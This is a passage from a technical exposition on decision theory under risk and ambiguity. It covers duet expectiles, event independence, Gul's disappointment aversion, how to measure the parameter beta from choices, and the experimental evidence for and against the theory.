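One way to return to a single probability is to assume again that acts with the same distribution are equally good. Another is to assume event independence, an axiom only about bets that Bruno de Finetti used in 1931 to derive subjective probability. It says that if a bet on $A$ is at least as good as a bet on $B$, this remains true when we add an event $C$ disjoint from both $A$ and $B$ to each of them. Bellini and colleagues prove that, on an infinite space, a duet expectile satisfies this axiom if and only if $P=Q$.

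To see why, consider a bet that pays 1 on $A$ and nothing otherwise. It is worth

$$\frac{\alpha P(A)}{\alpha P(A)+(1-\alpha)Q(A^c)},$$

where $A^c$ is the event that $A$ doesn't occur. If $A$ is very unlikely, $Q(A^c)$ is close to one and the value depends almost entirely on $P(A)$. If $A$ is almost certain, the value depends almost entirely on the probability of losing under $Q$. When $P$ and $Q$ differ, we can find small events that they rank differently. Let $\alpha=1/3$, and suppose that $A$ has probability 0.02 under $P$ and 0.03 under $Q$, while $B$ has 0.03 under $P$ and 0.02 under $Q$. The bet on $B$ is better, at 0.015 against 0.010. Now add everything outside $A$ and $B$ to both. The bet that loses only on $B$ is worth 0.960 and the bet that loses only on $A$ is worth 0.942, so the ranking has reversed.

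This argument works only if there are small enough events. In the four-state example with $Q=(0.4,0.3,0.15,0.15)$, a bet with more winning states always ranks above one with fewer, and bets with the same number of winning states are ranked by their probability of winning under $Q$. That ranking satisfies event independence although $P$ and $Q$ differ, so on a finite space the axiom doesn't imply $P=Q$.

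Whether event independence is a reasonable demand depends on what we think of another of Ellsberg's experiments. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". Adding green to both sides has reversed their ranking. No ordinary expectile can produce this pattern, whatever $\beta$ is, but a duet expectile can:

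| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$, for gains | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $Q$, for shortfalls | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With $\alpha=1/3$, the bet on red is worth 0.21 and the bet on blue 0.19, while "blue or green" is worth 0.55 and "red or green" 0.48. Each unknown colour gets a lower probability when the bet wins on it than when the bet loses on it. So someone can be averse to shared disappointments without having a single probability. The axiom that requires a single probability rules out these choices, which are the best-known evidence against it.

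### Are the priors of an expectile beliefs?

When $P$ and $Q$ are equal, the rule still has many priors. With $\beta=1$, an event that has probability 1/2 under $P$ has worst-case probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3. Someone might take this range as a sign that the person is unsure about the event.

A theorem from Marinacci (2002), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*, limits what such a set can mean. Suppose that a person's maxmin preference is probabilistically sophisticated under a probability $P$ without atoms. If all her priors agree on the probability of just one event, and that probability is neither 0 nor 1, then she is an expected-utility maximiser. A short argument shows how one event can have so much influence:

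1. Let all priors give $A$ the probability $c$, and let $a=P(A)$. Any other event with probability $a$ under $P$ makes an equally good bet, so the lowest probability that any prior gives it is also $c$. Applying this to the complements shows that the highest probability is $c$ too. The priors therefore agree on every event that has probability $a$ under $P$.
2. Take two small, disjoint events that are equally likely under $P$. Join the same third event to each, chosen so that both unions have probability $a$ under $P$. Every prior gives both unions the probability $c$, so it gives the two small events equal probabilities.
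3. Divide the states into $n$ events that are equally likely under $P$, with $n$ large. By step 2, every prior gives each of them $1/n$. Since we can make $n$ as large as we like, every prior equals $P$.

Expectiled utility with $\beta>0$ escapes because its priors never agree on such an event. If $P(E)=p$, their probabilities for $E$ range from

$$\frac{p}{1+\beta(1-p)}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{(1+\beta)p}{1+\beta p},$$

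and these limits coincide only when $p$ is 0 or 1. The odds at the upper limit are $(1+\beta)^2$ times the odds at the lower one, whatever the event.

If these priors were beliefs, the person would therefore doubt the odds of everything equally, including a coin she has tossed ten thousand times. That is possible, and her choices can't refute it. But most models of doubt about probabilities include some events with known odds, such as drawing red from Ellsberg's second urn, and Marinacci's theorem implies that a probabilistically sophisticated maxmin chooser can't accept known odds for such events while doubting the odds of others. So if someone with $\beta=1$ accepts that a coin is fair, the range from 1/3 to 2/3 must describe how she weights outcomes rather than what she believes.

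### Two benchmarks for ambiguity aversion

Is a person with $\beta=1$ averse to ambiguity, in the sense of disliking unknown probabilities? The answer depends on whom we count as neutral.

Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, starts from a list of events whose odds the person regards as known. She is uncertainty-averse if there is a probabilistically sophisticated preference that she agrees with whenever it favours an act that depends only on listed events over another act. *Ambiguity Made Precise* (Ghirardato and Marinacci, 1997) instead compares the person with expected-utility maximisers who have the same utility function as her. She is ambiguity-averse if there is one such maximiser she agrees with whenever that maximiser favours a sure outcome over an act.

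The person with $\beta=1$ is probabilistically sophisticated, so Epstein classifies her as neutral. But her value for an act is never above its expected utility under $P$, and is below it for every risky act, so Ghirardato and Marinacci classify her as averse.

Epstein's reason is that a probabilistically sophisticated person turns every act into a lottery before she evaluates it. She may show the Allais pattern, but never Ellsberg's, and he thinks a definition of uncertainty aversion should be about Ellsberg's. He also objects to treating a taste for mixing acts as evidence of such aversion. One of his examples can be read as a person who values bets on the 90-ball urn as follows, where winning pays 1:

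| Winning colours | Value |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/12 |
| Blue, or green | 1/6 each |
| Blue and green | 1/3 |
| Red and one other | 1/2 |

If she follows Choquet expected utility, these values make her a maxmin chooser who satisfies ambiguity hedging. But she would rather bet on blue, whose odds are unknown, than on red, whose odds are known. Epstein's definition does not count her as ambiguity averse, but the comparison with expected utility does, because she never values an act above its expected utility under equal probabilities for the three colours.

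The case for the other benchmark is that Epstein's list has to come from outside the person's preferences, as he acknowledges, while a comparison with sure outcomes needs no list. The comparison also detects doubts that a test of probabilistic sophistication can miss. Someone who values a bet on either colour of Ellsberg's red-and-black urn at 0.4, and can bet on nothing else, is probabilistically sophisticated, even if her low values come entirely from not knowing what is in the urn. She counts as averse if expected utility is the neutral benchmark. The drawback is that someone who knows the urn is half red, but gives the losing side more weight, also counts as averse.

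Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, later relied less on an outside list of unambiguous events by deriving them from choices. For expectiled utility, Epstein's benchmark seems more informative to us, provided that $P$ covers events with known odds as well as the others. The person is then indifferent between a bet on a coin and a bet on an urn if she thinks both are equally likely to win, and calling her ambiguity-averse would suggest that she prefers the coin. The name "ambiguity hedging" follows the other convention and is misleading for her.

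### Keeping one probability, but only for some events

The duet expectile gives up the single probability everywhere. *Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility* (Grant, Roorda and Yang, 2024) keeps one only for the events that the person can quantify. It identifies these events through a property of choices called decomposability. An event is decomposable if $f$ is better than $g$ whenever replacing $g$ by $f$ only on the event is an improvement and replacing it only outside the event is one too. Preferences over acts that depend only on such events satisfy betweenness, so they can show the Allais pattern.

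Any other act leaves the person knowing only that the outcome will belong to some set. In the 90-ball urn, a bet on blue pays nothing with probability 1/3, when the ball is red. With probability 2/3 it pays something in the set $\{0,1\}$, and she can't divide that probability any further. The value $v$ of an act then solves a balance equation,

$$\sum_Y \mu(Y)\,U(Y,v)=0,$$

where $\mu(Y)$ is the probability that all she knows is that the outcome lies in $Y$, and $U(Y,v)$ is the utility of that set measured against the act's own value.

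Expectiled utility fits into this equation. For a single outcome $x$, let $U$ be $x-v$ if $x$ is at least $v$, and $2(x-v)$ if it is lower. This is disappointment aversion with $\beta=1$. For the set $\{0,1\}$, suppose that she puts a weight of 0.6 on the utility of 0 and 0.4 on the utility of 1. The bets on the urn then have these values:

| Bet | Value |
|---|---|
| Red | 0.20 |
| Blue | 0.15 |
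| Blue or green | 0.50 |
| Red or green | 0.43 |

The values for red and for "blue or green" are the ordinary expectiles for chances of 1/3 and 2/3, so they depend only on $\beta$. The values for blue and for "red or green" also depend on the weight of 0.6. If we lower this weight to 0.5, blue is worth as much as red, and "red or green" is worth as much as "blue or green". In this model, $\beta$ therefore describes her attitude to disappointment and the weight describes her attitude to unknown odds, whereas a duet expectile has to represent both attitudes through the difference between $P$ and $Q$ and the weight $\alpha$.

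## Measuring the parameters from choices and testing the axioms

To measure $\beta$, an experimenter needs four answers from a person and no knowledge of her utility function. Bellini and colleagues propose these steps for any two outcomes $x$ and $y$, where $x$ is better:

1. Ask for the sure outcome $z$ that is as good as a fair coin toss for $x$ or $y$.
2. Ask for the sure outcome $z_+$ that is as good as a toss for $x$ or $z$, and the sure outcome $z_-$ that is as good as a toss for $z$ or $y$.
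3. Take $z$ as the preference midpoint of $z_+$ and $z_-$.
4. Find an event $F$ that makes the bet "$z_+$ if $F$ occurs, otherwise $z_-$" exactly as good as $z$.
5. Compute

$$\beta=\frac{2P(F)-1}{1-P(F)}.$$

Step 3 works because the better side of a fair toss has weight $\alpha=1/(2+\beta)$. If $u(x)=1$ and $u(y)=0$, the three sure outcomes have utilities $\alpha$, $\alpha(2-\alpha)$ and $\alpha^2$, and the average of the last two is $\alpha$. The formula in step 5 equals the odds of $F$ minus one, because a disappointment-averse person multiplies the odds of losing by $1+\beta$ and so weights the two sides of a bet equally only if the true odds of winning are $1+\beta$ to 1.

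Suppose a person has square-root utility and $\beta=1$, and the outcomes are 81 euros and nothing. Her three certainty equivalents are 9, 25 and 1 euros. If $P(F)=2/3$, she is indifferent between 9 euros and a bet that pays 25 euros if $F$ occurs and 1 euro otherwise, so the formula recovers $\beta=1$.

Small errors in $P(F)$ matter more for people with a high $\beta$:

| True $\beta$ | Correct $P(F)$ | Estimate if $P(F)$ is 0.03 too low | Estimate if $P(F)$ is 0.03 too high |
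|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 3.08 | 5.32 |

Errors in the earlier answers also affect the estimate of $\beta$. If the person says 10 euros instead of 9 in step 1 and answers the remaining questions correctly, the estimate is 1.17.

### Utility, and comparisons between people

Once we know $\beta$, further bets reveal utility. Set $u(81)=1$ and $u(0)=0$. For any amount $z$ in between, find an event $E$ such that a bet on $E$ for 81 euros or nothing is as good as $z$. Then

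$$u(z)=\frac{P(E)}{1+\beta(1-P(E))}.$$

The person in the example finds 36 euros as good as an 80% chance of 81 euros, which gives 36 euros a utility of 2/3. An experimenter who assumed expected utility would record a utility of 0.8.

The procedure includes a check, because $P(F)$ must equal $(1+\beta)/(2+\beta)$ for every pair of outcomes. If we start from 144 and 9 euros instead, her certainty equivalents are 36, 64 and 16 euros, and $P(F)$ is again 2/3. Someone whose $P(F)$ changes with the stakes doesn't follow Gul's theory. But passing the check supports the theory only weakly, because anyone who weights events independently of the stakes passes it, including people who follow rank-dependent utility. A harder test is to check other weights too. With $\beta=1$, an event that gets a weight of 1/4 must have a probability of 0.40, and one that gets 3/4 must have a probability of about 0.86.

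We can also compare two people's $\beta$ without comparing their utilities. Each person chooses between bets on the same two outcomes and his or her own midpoint between those outcomes. Bellini and colleagues show that the first person's $\beta$ is at least as high as the second's exactly when, for every event, the second takes the bet whenever the first does. If the outcomes are 81 euros and nothing, the person with square-root utility and $\beta=1$ has a midpoint of 20.25 euros and bets if the chance of winning is at least 2/3. Someone with linear utility and $\beta=0.5$ has a midpoint of 40.50 euros and bets if the chance is at least 0.6, even though he gives up twice as much sure money.

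### Recovering utility first

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva first recover utility from a person's firm rankings, which are those that survive every mixture with a third lottery, and then derive $\beta$. This works in theory, but no finite list of choices can show directly that a ranking is firm.

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul’s theory of disappointment aversion by the tradeoff method*, also start with utility, and their method is practical. It uses a technique that Wakker and Deneffe published in 1996. In the version for money, a participant compares two gambles:

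- a 2/3 chance of 1000 francs, and otherwise 500 francs
- a 2/3 chance of $x_1$ francs, and otherwise nothing

She states the $x_1$ that makes them equally good. The step from 1000 to $x_1$ compensates her for losing 500 francs on the worse side. Next, $x_1$ replaces the 1000 francs and she states an $x_2$, and so on up to $x_6$. Every step compensates for the same loss under the same weights, so all steps are equal in utility, whatever the weights are. If the starting amount $x_0$ has utility 0 and $x_6$ has utility 1, then $x_j$ has utility $j/6$.

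She then states the chance $p_j$ that makes a gamble for $x_6$ or $x_0$ as good as $x_j$ for sure. Each answer gives a separate estimate,

$$\beta=\frac{p_j-j/6}{(j/6)(1-p_j)},$$

and the theory requires all five estimates to agree. The question for $j=3$ is the same as the question about $F$.

### Is β constant?

The data came from two earlier experiments. In one, 40 economics students in France chose between gambles over monetary gains and losses. For gains, one randomly selected student played some of the choices for real money, while losses were hypothetical. In the other, 51 economics students in Spain, two of whom were later excluded, compared imaginary medical treatments that differed in the years of life they offered. That experiment fixed the chance of the better outcome at 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90%.

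The following table gives the share of participants with a positive $\beta$, with the weight or chance of the better outcome rising from left to right:

| | Lowest | | Middle | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary gains | 37.5% | 57.5% | 75% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Monetary losses | 5% | 22.5% | 40% | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Years of life | 4.2% | 25.6% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 91.3% |

In all three domains $\beta$ rose with the probability of the better outcome, and Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt rejected a constant $\beta$ at the 0.1% level. A researcher who asked only the middle question about gains would have classified three quarters of the participants as disappointment-averse without learning that $\beta$ varied with the probability.

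Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt offer the plausible explanation that people don't count on an unlikely success, so its absence hardly disappoints them, whereas missing a nearly certain success hurts. Of the disappointment theories they considered, only Loomes and Sugden's 1986 theory fits this pattern. In that theory, people compare outcomes with the gamble's expected utility, and their reaction grows more than proportionally with the difference.

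The results at low chances are a problem for other worst-case rules as well as Gul's. Suppose a person cares only about the distributions of acts and values a 10% chance of one unit of utility at more than 0.1. Given ten equally likely events, exactly one of which will occur, she values a bet on each at more than 0.1, but an equal mix of the ten bets yields 0.1 for sure. She values the mix less than any of the bets, which violates ambiguity hedging, so no worst-case rule can describe her.

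The way a question is asked may also affect the answer. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), 65 economics students in Murcia valued two health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. In one session, a student considered a gamble between full health and death, and stated the chance of full health that made it as good as $T$ years in poor health. In another, she stated how many years in poor health were as good as that same gamble. Expected utility and Gul's theory, for any $\beta$, both predict that she will answer $T$. Prospect theory allows another answer, because a person may judge gains and losses from a different starting point in each question. Across the five methods, the answers clearly violated expected utility, and prospect theory was the most consistent with the data, although it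 improved on expected utility only where one of the options was certain.

This affects the procedure for $\beta$, which always compares a bet with a sure outcome. The first three questions ask for amounts and the last asks for a probability. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Hershey and Schoemaker in which questions about probabilities gave systematically higher utilities than questions about amounts. People with that tendency would state too high a $P(F)$, so an expected-utility maximiser among them would look disappointment-averse. An experimenter can reduce the risk by finding each answer through a series of choices instead of asking participants to name a number.

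### Betweenness and the single probability

The results of earlier experiments on betweenness depend on how one treats errors in people's choices. According to Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, Camerer and Ho found systematic violations in 1994. But when Camerer and Ho allowed for random error, Gul's theory fitted their data about as well as prospect theory did. In 2006 Blavatskyy showed that random errors could explain most of the violations observed until then. Broader comparisons of theories also disagree. Hey and Orme (1994) found that Gul's theory fitted their data poorly, while Morone and Schmidt (2002) found that it predicted people's buying and selling prices better than expected utility and several of its rivals.

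More recent findings look worse for the theory. Honda and Sun's *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2024) describes a 2025 experiment by McGranaghan and co-authors that linked several versions of the Allais paradox. The most common pattern included a robust attraction to mixtures, but betweenness implies that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two. The paper also reports Jain's 2024 study, in which many violations of independence went against negative certainty independence, which every disappointment-averse person satisfies. In a third experiment, by Dembo and co-authors, most participants departed from expected utility mainly by ranking options inconsistently or by passing over clearly better ones. No value of $\beta$ can account for such choices, and neither can any other rule that gives each lottery one value and prefers better distributions.

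Expectiled utility allows Allais's pattern but not Ellsberg's, because it assumes a single reference probability. Describing someone who shows both patterns takes a richer theory, such as the one Dean and Ortoleva proposed in 2017. An experimenter can check for Ellsberg's pattern by repeating the first question with his red-and-black urn. If the person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, expectiled utility implies that her certainty equivalent for either bet should be the same as for the fair coin. A lower one indicates a dislike of unknown odds, and fitting it with a higher $\beta$ would mistake that dislike for disappointment aversion.

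### Raising the worst outcome

Honda and Sun also propose a choice pattern that Gul's theory excludes for risk-averse people. Someone chooses between two gambles:

| | 90% chance | Remaining 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0 dollars | 150 dollars |
| Riskier | 0 dollars | 100 or 200 dollars, equally likely |

She prefers the riskier gamble. When 90 dollars replaces the common worst outcome of 0, she prefers the safer one.

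To see why the theory excludes this, let $w$ be the worst outcome. As long as $w$ is the only disappointing outcome, both gambles give their better outcomes a total weight of $0.1/(1+0.9\beta)$, and the riskier gamble exceeds the safer one in value by

$$\frac{0.1}{1+0.9\beta}\left(\frac{u(100)+u(200)}{2}-u(150)\right).$$

This doesn't depend on $w$, so raising $w$ can't reverse the choice. The argument would fail if 100 dollars were also a disappointing outcome in the riskier gamble. With concave utility and $\beta\ge0$, that can't happen while $w$ is below about 94 dollars, because the gamble is then worth less than 100 dollars. With other parameters, the theory allows at most one reversal as $w$ rises.

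Honda and Sun observed reversals of this kind. They gave participants a list of ten pairs of gambles, with the worst outcome rising from one pair to the next, and each participant marked the row where she would switch, if any. Of the 217 participants (150 online and 67 in a laboratory), 120 switched, 57 from the riskier to the safer gamble, as in the example, and 63 the other way.

We find this weaker evidence against Gul's theory than the number of switchers suggests. In every row, the two gambles had the same expected payoff. So as long as only the worst outcome disappoints, someone with linear utility and any $\beta\ge0$ is indifferent between them and may switch anywhere. If her utility is slightly curved, she is still nearly indifferent. With $\beta=1$ and utility equal to money to the power 0.89 (the median estimate for gains in Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt's data), the two gambles in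 the example are each worth about 5.50 dollars and differ in value by about 3 cents. In the online sessions, no prize exceeded 8 dollars.

Near-indifference would also produce the nearly even split between the two directions. In a pilot session with 14 participants who could switch freely, those who switched did so about four times on average. However, 101 of the 120 switchers also switched in the next task, compared with 40 of the 97 others, so people do differ consistently, though a habit of switching somewhere in the middle would also produce this consistency. A sharper test would measure the amount that has to replace 150 dollars to make the gambles equally good. Under Gul's theory, this amount stays the same as the worst outcome rises, until 100 dollars becomes disappointing.

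An experimenter has to measure utility before testing disappointment hedging directly with the acts (0, 1, 2, 13) and (2, 1, 0, 13). If the payoffs are in money, concave utility is already a reason to prefer an equal mix of the two acts to either one alone.

### Describing people and advising them

A rule that describes most people badly may still be a good one to adopt, just as people's errors in arithmetic are no reason to abandon arithmetic. The tests above therefore don't show that someone who wants protection against disappointment should avoid expectiled utility. They matter more if she adopts it because it reflects her feelings. If missing an unlikely prize barely hurts her but missing a nearly certain one hurts a lot, a constant $\beta$ misrepresents what she wants to avoid.

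Researchers also disagree about whether advice on decisions should take disappointment into account. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt cite Loomes and Sugden, who see nothing irrational in maximising expected satisfaction when that satisfaction includes foreseen disappointment. Others, including Savage, were reluctant to give up expected utility as a standard for good decisions.

An adviser who sides with Savage still needs to measure disappointment aversion, because she has to learn the client's utilities from the client's choices. Suppose a client finds living with back pain as good as a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death within a week. Expected utility would give back pain a utility of 0.90. If the client has $\beta=1$, the correct utility is $0.9/1.1$, or about 0.82, so using 0.90 would make treatment look less worthwhile than it is. Since measured values of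 $\beta$ rise with the chance of success, the adviser should use one measured at high chances. The client may also want to use a different $\beta$ for the decision itself than the one that corrects her answers.

### Choosing β on purpose

Someone who adopts the rule deliberately can choose $\beta$ by asking how wrong her probabilities might be. The worst case multiplies the odds of bad outcomes by $1+\beta$, so she needs to decide what inflation of the odds her choice should withstand:

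| Her estimate of a bad event | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 27% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% | 80% |

If she has a record of past forecasts, she can compare it with this table. A planner whose projects fail 27% of the time when she predicts 20% would need $\beta=0.5$ to cover the error. If she worries about a rival forecast, she can divide its probability for each state by her own, and divide the largest ratio by the smallest. The result is the smallest value of $1+\beta$ that covers the rival forecast. For four states that she thinks equally likely and a rival forecast of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives $\beta=3$.

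The same coefficient $\beta$ applies to every event, which is a drawback when a decision maker doubts some of her probabilities more than others. To allow for a rare disaster being ten times as likely as she thinks, she would need a $\beta$ of about 9, and the rule would then treat a fair coin as having a 91% chance of landing on the losing side. If she doubts only a few of her probabilities, a set of priors that varies only those would suit her better.

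She can test her choice of $\beta$ on a bet with an even chance of winning 150 euros or losing 100. At stakes small enough for utility to be nearly linear, a person with $\beta=1$ refuses this bet, because she would need a gain of at least 200 euros to accept it. If she would take the bet, she has to either lower her $\beta$ to 0.5 or less, or accept that following the rule will sometimes mean acting against her inclination.
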